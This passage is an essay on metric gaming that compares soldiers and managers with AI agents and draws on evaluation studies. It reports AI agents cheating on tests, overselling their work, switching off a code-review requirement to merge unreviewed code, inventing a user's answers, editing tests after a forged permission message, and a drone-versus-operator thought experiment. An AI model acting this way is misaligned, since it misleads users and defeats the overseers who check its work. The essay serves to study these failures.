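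OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR wrote that it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. If later models misbehaved much less, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero on SWE-Bench Pro is the kind of improvement that could raise this worry, although there is no evidence in the figures that Astra was hiding anything.

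### People and the same scores

METR also has people do its tasks so that it can compare them with models, and it pays them more for better scores. By June 2025, it knew of only one person who had cheated in the way models do. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, which a few did. METR acknowledges that people might have behaved more like the models without these easier options.

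Developers have much more at stake, because a high public ranking helps sell a model. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that one of the company's models improved by 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of reinforcement learning. Its new score of about 64 per cent would have put it first, ahead of much larger models. Poolside became suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks, and traced the jump to an exploit. A less careful company could have published the score without misreporting the benchmark result.

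A developer can also cheat through the program that surrounds the model, which decides what text the model receives. If the developer wrote the benchmark's answers into that text, the model could get a perfect score while faithfully following its instructions. Someone reading a ranking that shows only scores could not tell this from real ability. An auditor would have to read what the program sent to the model as well as what the model did.

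Luo and colleagues cite BenchJack, an automated auditing project that achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks. Its purpose was to expose the benchmarks' flaws, but a developer who wanted a better ranking could exploit the same flaws without disclosing them.

### Ordinary work

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and agents may behave differently at work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, a research organisation, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from Transluce itself and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Transluce says misconduct by such agents is becoming more serious, and cites a July 2026 incident in which, by its account, an OpenAI agent broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

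An AI judge looked for overselling, where an agent's report would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. It also looked for agents that weakened the review of their own work without permission. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or was blatant, for instance because the agent's reasoning showed it knew a claim was false. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

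The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions and severe weakening of review in 1.9 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. Each rate is about 1.1 per cent across both groups. The difference between the groups could come from the users, the projects or the models, and the study can't separate these. Neither group is a random sample of how people use coding agents. The definition of overselling doesn't require intent, so not every case is metric gaming.

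In one severe case, a project's rules required a reviewer to approve any change before it was merged into the main version of the code. An AI agent told the user that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging the change. It then switched off the review requirement, merged the change and switched the requirement back on. The unreviewed code went live automatically.

Another agent had to interview a user about a product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned empty replies to all sixteen questions. After each one, the agent reasoned as if the user had chosen a particular option, and it saved these choices as the user's decisions. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up.

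## Conditions that make substitution more likely

The agent that invented its user's answers could not get real ones because the tool for asking questions was broken. It might have behaved differently with a working tool, or with a user who read each answer as it came in. Most real cases combine several conditions. Colombian officers had strong incentives, fewer and fewer real guerrillas to count, and local courts too weak to expose them. We can't tell from the history alone how much each of these mattered. A study that changes one condition and holds the others fixed gives better evidence, but such studies don't exist for every condition.

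### A wide gap between the measure and the goal

*Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), an article for managers, claims that treating a measure as the goal does more damage when the measure is a poorer match for the strategy it stands for. Suppose a factory wants high-quality products. If it judges a production manager by whether his ball bearings have exactly the right diameter, treating that measure as the goal may do no harm. If it judges him by how many products customers return, he can offer to handle complaints personally and record the returns as "rework", or he can lower quality and gamble that customers won't bother to send the products back. The claim is sensible, but the article supports it with examples like this one rather than an experiment that varied the mismatch.

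*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this in coding agents. It gave agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a data-file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test did both in a single query. The specification required such combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The paper defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

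The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on visible and held-out tests widened as the projects grew. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the model solution. The worst gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, however.

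Longer programs are harder to write, and they also had fewer tests per line of code. The shortest projects had an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines. The longest had 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The trend therefore can't show whether agents were struggling with bigger programs or taking advantage of sparser testing.

When the researchers added visible tests of combined features to the same projects, the gap on the database project fell from 35 to 9 points. It rose by 25 points on a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a machine can run, and hardly moved on several other projects. The agent on the database project could evidently have done better from the start, since it did so once the score required it, although the new tests also gave it more information about what to build. Where the gap didn't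 move, the agent probably couldn't build the program at all. Much of what the benchmark counts as reward hacking may therefore be a lack of ability, and Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare.

### Strong pressure on the score

Accounting researchers call it *surrogation* when managers lose sight of a strategy and act as though its measure were the goal. Surrogation can cause substitution without any gaming, as with the new hotel cleaner who believes that "doing a room" means bed, bin and spray. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) explains surrogation using the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory that people who face a hard question unwittingly answer an easier one. For example, managers may judge whether the survey score went up instead of whether customers are delighted, which is harder to tell.

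In two experiments, Choi and colleagues compared pay based on a single measure of a strategy with pay based on several. As they had predicted, people were more prone to surrogation with the single measure. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, which draws on this research, suggests that several measures remind people that none of them captures the whole strategy. Ridgway's cases with several measures also went wrong, so adding measures may reduce the problem without removing it.

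In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), people on performance pay surrogated significantly more than people on fixed pay. The 80 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, acted as managers and made decisions about a short business case. Everyone got $2.50 for taking part and could receive up to $9 in total, depending on their group and their choices. Whether the company in the case had a rigid or a flexible culture made no significant difference, but with only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

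Performance pay makes surrogation worse, but *Surrogation*, a later study, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it, even when nobody's pay depended on the measure. The study also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the real goal in mind. Both results fit Ridgway's claim that staff will treat a measure as a definition of their job even when it is kept only for information.

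People seem to need more pressure to lie about reaching a goal than to forget it. In *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, Chao and Larkin (2026) found that a target alone produced minimal cheating. Cheating increased substantially when they framed the target as a comparison with other people or raised the extra pay for better results. However, these experiments differ too much from the surrogation studies for a strict comparison.

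Two other experiments varied the managers' situation instead of their pay. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, people who had helped select the strategy surrogated less. According to Akinyele, merely discussing a strategy did not necessarily have this effect. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a more flexible measurement system also reduced surrogation, at least when business conditions were changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

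Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to separate the effect of a measure from the effect of pressure to raise it. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent while the bank was pushing them to sell more products to each customer. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* blames the daily counting of sales, without which there could have been no quotas or bonuses. But counting alone might have done little harm, and employees under investigation cited pressure more often than bonuses. The bank later abolished its sales goals, stopped paying staff for these sales and adopted at least a dozen new measures, so its later record can't show whether the count or the pressure was responsible.

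Training on a score is the nearest equivalent of a bonus for a learned system. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined the effect of this training in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want.

Four of the settings are small office jobs. A customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but can withhold it from angry ones. A data-entry agent can make up an answer to a task whose instructions are missing. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant, and a sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. Two other settings use easy and hard programming puzzles in which one test is wrong, much as in ImpossibleBench. The last two are multiple-choice questions. In one, the researchers tell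 the model that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points. In the other, the model chooses between a bad action with a high reward and a good action without one.

The customer-service agent might also leave out the link by accident, so the researchers counted only how much more often it did so with angry customers than with friendly ones. They used a similar comparison for the email assistant, with a message that recommended a replacement for a different product as the baseline.

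One study tested four pairs of models that anyone can download. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model's rate of gaming was higher than the first's in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. All the training included maths and coding problems, and some of the models had also trained on a broader range of tasks. The rise outside coding may therefore mean that the models had learned something more general than coding tricks, or only that some of them had practised similar tasks.

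The training also made the models more capable. Some of the earlier models made too little progress on data entry to have a chance to cheat, which would exaggerate the effect of training on willingness to cheat. The researchers had no access to the training, so they couldn't tell whether it had rewarded exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

*SpecBench* describes a case in which pressure on the score came from selection alone. A search program repeatedly made versions of the C compiler and kept building on whichever passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. In another, the agent had run the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table for its own "compiler" to look up. The search program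 selected this version because it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests, although it passed none of the held-out ones.

### A task too hard to do honestly

The American officers with too little time for their mandatory training falsified their records, but nobody tested whether they would have been honest if less training had been required. With AI systems, researchers have varied the difficulty directly. Thaman's harder tasks raised the exploit rate of all 13 models, and ImpossibleBench, whose tasks cannot be passed honestly, produced some very high exploit rates.

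A difficult task can give an agent more reason to cheat but also make successful cheating harder. In the eight-setting study, models gamed the easy puzzles more often on average than the hard ones. A solution counted as gaming only if it passed every test, including the wrong one, and a model that can't solve a hard puzzle will usually fail some of the correct tests.

Substitution can also be more likely when an agent has no option to give up. Three of the eight settings contained tasks that no model could complete honestly. Telling models they could skip such a task or give up sharply reduced gaming among OpenAI's and xAI's models, but among the others gaming stayed the same or rose slightly. The effect was clearest in data entry, where every model given this option made up the missing answer less than 3 per cent of the time, except xAI's Grok 4, at 7 per cent. The option helped much less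 with the puzzles. Perhaps a missing instruction is easier to recognise as someone else's mistake than a wrong test, which a model may take for a fault in its own code.

### Do more capable systems do it more?

An agent has to find an exploit before it can use one, which suggests that substitution should increase with ability. In 2022, Pan and others supported this with experiments that varied several factors, including agents' size and training time. In one experiment, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents joined the traffic normally. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, because merging would slow the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stationary car never arrived. The change came abruptly once the agent was large enough, so a developer who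 had tested only smaller agents would have had no warning.

*SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, found by contrast that models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have larger gaps between their results on visible and held-out tests. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Strong models also had large gaps. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods the researchers tried.

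The eight-setting study varied how much each model could reason instead of comparing different models. For some models, the researchers raised the limit from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. All six models gamed more often with more reasoning, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales job, for example, more reasoning made the Claude models more honest but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less honest. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

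The choice of task can produce opposite answers even when the models are the same. Suppose that a model always does a task honestly if it can, and otherwise uses an exploit if it can find one. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Can do ordinary tasks honestly | Can find an exploit | Exploit rate on ordinary tasks | Exploit rate on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
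| Middling | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 90% |

Cheating rises steadily with ability on impossible tasks, but on ordinary tasks it rises and then falls. A study that uses ordinary tasks may show only the fall if all its models are fairly good. *SpecBench* measures something different, because a program that fails the held-out tests widens the gap even if the agent never looked for an exploit, and weak models write more of these programs.

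Real models also differ in how often they use an exploit they have found, depending on how their developers trained them. In the eight-setting study, Grok 4 gamed the most and two Claude models the least, but all the models dated from 2025, and such rankings don't last. Luo and colleagues found that the violation rate rose steeply between two Anthropic models and then fell again. Comparing models from different developers, or even different generations from one developer, confounds differences in ability with differences in training.

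A more capable model can probably carry out more exploits. Whether it uses them more often depends on how much of the work it can do honestly and on what its training rewarded, so neither side of the dispute has found a general rule.

### A check within the agent's reach

Keeping the check away from the agent prevented most of the exploits in Thaman's experiment. The evidence about people comes from comparisons. Across Colombian districts, for example, false reports rose most where courts were weak.

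A check may also be off limits unless someone gives permission to change it. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied this using seven software repairs from ImpossibleBench, each with one test that contradicts correct behaviour. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were told not to modify the tests. In some runs they read that another agent had edited a test without penalty, and in others that someone had blocked and reversed the edit. In another group of runs, a forged message claimed that a human in charge had given them permission to make the edit.

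The agents edited tests in three of 52 runs with the forged message and in none of 150 runs without it. Sol made two of these edits. Gemini made the third and reversed it on its next turn. Fable never edited a test, and under the stricter of two sets of instructions it reported the problem to a human in every run.

Sol made both of its edits when it had a full set of tools, including a text editor. In the seven runs with those tools and the forged message, it considered the edit five times. In seven runs with more limited tools, where any edit required a formally written patch, it considered the edit once and never made it. This is what one would expect if easy access matters, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. Zhang also points out that the full tools let the agents do more in general, so ease of editing was not the only difference.

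Zhang treats acting on the forged message as a failure, because the original prohibition still stood and nothing proved where the message came from. An agent that believed the message would have thought its principal wanted the edit, so its mistake would be gullibility rather than metric gaming, though the company would be left with the same worthless test.

Another agent's example had no visible effect, but this is weak evidence that agents ignore one another. The stricter instructions told them never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. The looser instructions left this out, but Sol had only six runs that combined them with a peer's example. Every message also told the agents that they couldn't satisfy the tests by changing the program. Agents in ImpossibleBench had to discover this for themselves, which may be one reason they cheated much more.

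Zhang also let three agents work together and share a message board. Zhang designed the study after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents shared techniques. When one of the three agents posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code before acting on it. Larger groups may behave differently. Zhang cites work by Paglieri and others on large groups of research agents, in which exploits could spread through shared systems, though other agents reported the cheating.

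### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Principals often use a proxy because they can't wait for the outcome. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) observes that customers can rate only what they notice at once. They know whether a mechanic was friendly, but may not learn whether he fixed the brakes properly until long after they fill in the survey. If his bonus depends on the survey, he has a reason to spend time on being friendly at the expense of the repair.

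Delay can also protect an agent from the consequences of missing the task. American officers in Vietnam usually left their commands well before anyone could tell whether they had helped to win over the countryside. But this example doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the officers also faced strong pressure and counted their own kills.

Coding agents may face the same problem. Automated tests can score a program in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether other programmers can maintain it. Training on the tests alone would not reward a model for writing maintainable code. This is a plausible guess, but none of the experiments described here varied how long the outcome took to appear.

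In the table below, "tested" means researchers varied the condition or compared systems before and after it changed. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from real cases or statistical comparisons between them. "Conjectured" means the argument is mainly theoretical.

| Condition | People | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap between measure and goal | Inferred | Tested, with mixed results |
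| Strong pressure on the score | Tested | Tested, though training also changed ability |
| Task too hard to do honestly | Inferred | Tested |
| Agent able to find exploits | Conjectured | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Check within the agent's reach | Inferred | Tested |
| Apparent permission to alter the check | Conjectured | Tested, in very few runs |
| Outcome late or never seen | Inferred | Conjectured |

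## How military and learned-system cases differ

Researchers can rerun a learned system's task with one condition changed, but they can't do the same with a military case, for example by removing the raids from the spring of 1915. Several other differences between the two kinds of case are smaller than they look.

| | Soldiers | Learned systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the substitution | Fear, sympathy, ambition or impossible demands | Behaviour that training rewarded | Partly of kind |
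| Knowledge of what the principal wants | Usually good | None in early programs, often good in language models | Of degree |
| Cost of being caught | Court martial, dismissal or prison | A lower score or retraining | Of kind |
| Collusion | Grows through contact | Copies act alike without contact, and some exchange messages | Partly of kind |
| An enemy who affects the measure | Usual | Only in some tasks | Of degree |
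| Wait for the result | Days to decades | Seconds to months | Of degree |
| Rerunning the episode | Impossible | Usually possible | Of kind |

### Motives and penalties

The soldiers in the trenches already wanted to live before their shells were counted, and the count only gave them a way to hide that they were avoiding combat. In a program trained from scratch, the score itself creates the tendency to game it. The boat in *CoastRunners* circled its lagoon only because the game's points had reinforced circling. A developer who finds such a fault can correct the score and retrain the program. The British command corrected its measure by ordering raids, which made the men fight but didn't change how much they wanted to live.

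The Colombian case is closer to how AI systems are trained. In at least one brigade, officers who missed their quota of bodies had to leave, so the army kept those who reported the most, much as a developer keeps the version of a program that scores highest. Language models also differ from the boat in how they are trained. Dharna and colleagues explain that developers first train these models on vast amounts of internet text and only then use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as coding. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning with habits from human writing that no developer chose to reward.

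A soldier can also weigh a punishment before he acts. Once commanders had court-martialled several men, spoken truces became rare even among soldiers who had never faced a court. A penalty in training affects a program only after the program has tried the exploit and the scoring procedure has caught it. Some language models do respond to a warning in their instructions, but as far as anyone knows they have nothing like leave or liberty to lose.

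### Accomplices, enemies and records

A truce needed two battalions that could hurt each other, and outgoing troops who explained the local rules to their replacements. Copies of one model need no such arrangement, because if training has taught the model to look for published fixes, a thousand copies will look for them without communicating. Agents that do share techniques, as some did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, are more like troops briefing their replacements. An investigator who finds the same exploit in a hundred runs should therefore not assume that the agents conspired. She also should not rely on another copy of the model to review the work, because it may miss the same things.

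In war, the enemy partly controls what the principal measures. North Vietnam could limit its losses by refusing to fight, so the American count of enemy dead depended on its decisions as well as on American effort. A software bug stays the same however a programmer counts repairs. But game-playing programs face opponents, and a learned system controlling a weapon would too, so this difference comes more from the task than from the agent.

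Results also arrive at different speeds. Colombia's special court was still revising its count of victims 18 years after the Soacha scandal, while automated tests can score a program in minutes. Fast results give a program more chances to find an exploit and its developer more chances to notice one. Records of learned systems can be far more complete than a battalion's report of rounds fired, since monitoring software can log every command.

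These advantages are smaller outside the laboratory. Once an agent has merged unreviewed code into a live product, nobody can fully undo the effects on its users. Researchers with a full record may also be unable to answer the most useful question. METR could see that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, but not how well it would have done without cheating.

### Knowing soldiers and blind machines

Older programs fit the common assumption that machines, unlike soldiers, game a measure without knowing it. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program that searched for useful concepts and for new rules of thumb to guide its own search. It assigned each concept or rule a numerical worth. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a run in which the worth of one new rule kept rising. Lenat found that the rule did nothing useful and was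 locating the concepts with the highest worth and entering its own name as their creator.

Ukrainian drone units that claim each other's hits know whose hits they were. Eurisko's rule did something similar, but it was a chance variation that happened to collect credit, so Johnson is right to say that it had "in effect" learned to cheat.

The assumption that a system doesn't know what people want fits language models badly. OpenAI's o3, for example, told METR that its planned exploit was not what the user intended. Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on internet text still show the older failures and can even make them worse. If ignorance of human wishes were the main cause, these models should have reduced the failures, because they can describe those wishes rather well. But they are also better at finding exploits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what they know.

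Soldiers don't always know that they are meeting the measure but missing the task. Some American officers had signed so many false training reports that they no longer saw a moral question in doing so. In a review of Daddis's book on Vietnam, the historian Conrad Crane endorses its argument that the Army mistook effort for progress in its assessments. A staff officer who sincerely believed the figures was not gaming them.

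What "knowing" means is less clear for a model than for a soldier. A soldier's letters show what he knew, and his reasons are familiar. A model's statement that an exploit is unwanted shows that it has the information, but the statement may not have influenced what it did. Training could have reinforced the exploit anyway. The practical test is to remind the model of the user's wishes and see whether its behaviour changes. Reminders changed GPT-5's behaviour on impossible puzzles but had hardly any effect on o3 in METR's runs.

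### A fleet built from loopholes

Eurisko is best known for winning a national tournament of *Traveller*, a futuristic war game, in 1981 and 1982. Players designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits and fought with it. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that he started the program with a conventional design of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle, looked for rules that would have predicted the winner, and used them to guide its next changes. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

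Most opponents brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In the usual battle, Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko's fleet had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

Some of the fleet's strengths depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on a crew, for instance, reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet also had one tiny ship too agile for any normal enemy to hit. It could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle would start again. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered.

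The organisers banned repairs. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes, Housman (1982) notes that some games had lasted more than 400 turns. Eurisko then won under the new rules with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

Lenat had set the program the task of winning, so by his standard the score was the task, although this looks like a textbook case of metric gaming. He writes that the program found loopholes and few lessons for real naval design, and that this was "not in itself bad" because he wanted to win the tournament. The organisers presumably wanted battles between plausible fleets, so they had more reason to complain than he did. A navy that built the winning fleet would have had the most reason to complain.

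Lenat read Eurisko's results every morning, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent. Another entrant came second with a similar but less extreme fleet.

A surprising solution can be either a discovery or an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, played a move so odd that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and professionals have since studied it. In Go the rules define the whole task, so a legal winning move can't be a loophole. But in a simulated war, a winning tactic may reveal something about war or only about the simulation.

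### Dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA, a US military research agency, had programs fly simulated F-16 fighters against each other. *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (DARPA, 2020) reports that a program built by Heron Systems, a small company, beat those of seven other companies and then defeated an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

The agent, Falco, had been trained by reinforcement learning on at least four billion examples. Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes what the simulation left out. Neither side fired a gun, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long. Falco received exact information about both aircraft, which let it aim more finely than a person can. The simulator also omitted the safety rules of real training, which require pilots to stay 500 feet apart and avoid nearly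 head-on shots. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits.

The pilot, known by his callsign Banger, said that training under those rules had left him uncomfortable with flying so close or taking such shots, and that the AI exploited this. His habits helped him avoid collisions, which the score did not take into account. The training limits do not apply in combat, but a collision can still kill a pilot.

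Everyone involved knew these conditions, so Falco's use of them was hardly a hidden exploit. But Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said Falco could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He did not identify one. Researchers could look for it by changing the simulator, for example by making the position data less exact, and rerunning the fights. Flights in real aircraft are a harder test. *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, an encyclopaedia entry, records a 2024 test of a successor on the X-62A aircraft, although this doesn't settle what Falco had relied on in 2020.

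The fifth and last fight also showed how an enemy can use a known weakness. Earlier versions of Falco had dropped below the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. Banger took the fight down to that altitude, apparently hoping for the same mistake. Heron had already trained Falco out of it, and had to do so before the event because the rules allowed the pilot, but not the program, to learn during it.

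### The drone that did not kill its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. The drone killed the operator, he said, because his refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers deducted points for killing him, it destroyed the communication tower that carried his orders.

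After the story spread widely, Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to the conference organiser's correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at one base. That is possible, but Hamilton himself said the Air Force had never run the simulation, so the story is not evidence of what a military system has done.

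He did maintain that the outcome was plausible, and a simple example shows how it could arise. Suppose a mission has ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator refuses three of them. A drone that obeys scores 7, while one that stops the refusals and destroys every site scores 10. A penalty of more than 3 points for killing the operator makes that option score below 7, but the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower instead.

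The drone gains by killing its operator only if it may fire when it receives no reply. If silence counted as a refusal, killing the operator would leave it with no points. The trainers could also give the drone a point for each target it spared on orders, so that obedience would score 10 too. But the drone might then learn to propose doubtful targets just to have them refused.

A program can learn to kill its operator in a simulation only if someone has included the operator and the tower as things it can hit, and it happens to try during training. The thought experiment is a reasonable warning about scoring systems in which human control lowers the score, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

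### Orders that state a purpose

Armies use *mission command* to keep subordinates from following orders too literally. A senior officer assigns a task and states its purpose, known as the *commander's intent*, but leaves the method largely to the subordinate. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* explains that this statement allows subordinates to use their judgement and depart from the plan when something unforeseen happens.

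Suppose a platoon has orders to hold a bridge, and the enemy starts to cross at a ford two miles upstream. Soldiers who know only the order stay at the bridge. If they also know that the purpose is to keep the enemy on the far bank until nightfall, they can move to the ford.

The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* sets out what this requires. Leaders at every level need sound judgement. Seniors and subordinates need confidence in each other, which comes from long acquaintance and shared experience, and they should talk directly and in person when they can. Subordinates also need to be loyal to their seniors' objectives. According to the manual, commanders should work this way in peacetime too, since people accustomed to close supervision in barracks won't suddenly show initiative in the field.

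A commander's statement of intent can itself be unclear. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer draws on observations of US Army exercises, where company commanders often issued such long guidance under that heading that it was hard to tell the purpose from the plan. He blames this for missions that fell short.

A clear statement of purpose would have done little to help the British command in 1915, because the troops already knew it wanted them to weaken the enemy. They didn't share that aim, and more freedom to choose their methods would have made the truces easier to keep. Commander's intent helps willing subordinates who might misunderstand, but it is a poor remedy for those who understand the aim and want something else.

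The boat-racing program could not have used a statement of intent, because the score was its only information about what its developers wanted. A language model can read such a statement and often restates it accurately. It can also have the technical skill for the task, but it may not reliably act on the purpose when a shortcut would pass the check. GLM-5.2, for example, took the ban on reading the solution literally. A platoon leader who interpreted orders that way would soon lose his commander's confidence.

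That confidence is also harder to build with a learned system. An officer learns over months how a lieutenant handles the unexpected. A developer may have thousands of records of a model's work, but they cover only one version on the tasks it has met, and the next version may behave differently. An agent free to depart from instructions can also misjudge their purpose, so it needs to recognise when to stop and ask.

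### Measures of performance and effectiveness

Military doctrine also distinguishes two kinds of measure. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence, which works on cooperation between NATO forces and civilians, defines a *measure of performance* as one that shows whether an action was completed. A *measure of effectiveness* describes the situation and helps a commander judge whether it is changing as intended and on time. The hundred rounds a battalion fired each day were a measure of performance. Headquarters needed a measure of effectiveness, such as the number of fit men the Germans opposite still had.

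For a coding agent, "ran the tests and changed four files" describes performance, while a drop in customer complaints about the bug would be a sign of effectiveness. Even a passing test can be a measure of performance rather than effectiveness if the agent wrote the test.

The distinction can be hard to apply. Crane writes that the team drafting a new American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 found choosing such measures its hardest task. In Vietnam, the main measure of the campaign to win over the countryside relied on the judgement of more than 250 district advisers, most of whom spoke the language poorly and knew little of the local culture. One frustrated officer wished that people's "ears would light up" once the Army had won them over.

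American doctrine has been inconsistent about the distinction between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. The U.S. Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020) removed the manual's detailed discussion of the two because both are types of indicator. Its successor, ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), gives them their own appendix. The reason for the removal was partly sound, because a measure of effectiveness is still a proxy that people can game. But the distinction prompts a commander to ask whether a number describes his own side's activity or the result of that activity. That question could have helped the staff in Saigon, who received 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

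If a unit reports its own performance, the commander depends on its honesty. The overseer of a learned system does not have to rely on the system's own reports if separate software records what it does. In both cases, judging effectiveness requires evidence from others, such as villagers, customers or prisoners, because even a complete log of an agent's commands does not show whether they achieved their purpose.

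## How checks work and how they are gamed in turn

Evidence from customers or prisoners is less useful once agents know exactly how their principal will use it. The hotel manager could ask guests about their bathrooms, but a cleaner who knew which guests the manager would ask could clean only those guests' bathrooms.

A check can remove the motive for substitution, prevent it, or only reveal it afterwards. If the manager pays by the hour, the cleaner gains nothing by logging extra rooms. If a supervisor has to open the bathroom door before the cleaner can log a room, the cleaner can't log a dirty one. If the supervisor inspects some rooms at the end of the month, she learns what the cleaner did, but only after guests have slept in them.

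### Designing a measure that is harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to design measures that are less rewarding to game, and the drawbacks of each.

The manager could keep secret which parts of a room count. The cleaner then does best to clean all of it, provided he knows what a clean room is. If he doesn't, the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy also doesn't last. People work out from past rewards what counted, and supervisors judged by the same results have a reason to leak it. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy suits measures that are used once and then replaced, such as exam papers, although pupils can still prepare for the usual types of question.

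She could instead throw a die each day to decide whether the bed, the floor or the bathroom counts. Even a cleaner who knows the odds would gain little by neglecting one of the three. But two cleaners who do the same work may get different pay, which seems unfair, and the random weights won't match how much she cares about each part. However, if she assigns different measures to different cleaners at random, she can later compare the measures' effects.

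Using several measures covers more of the task, which reduces the pressure to neglect the parts that would otherwise go unmeasured. A school scored only on reading and arithmetic, for example, gets no credit for teaching science or art. A second measure can also expose a false first one, as the count of captured weapons did for the body count in the Mekong Delta. But each new measure must itself be protected against gaming, since adding exams doesn't help if pupils cheat in all of them. Having more measures may also make it harder for people who want to do the job well to tell what to aim for.

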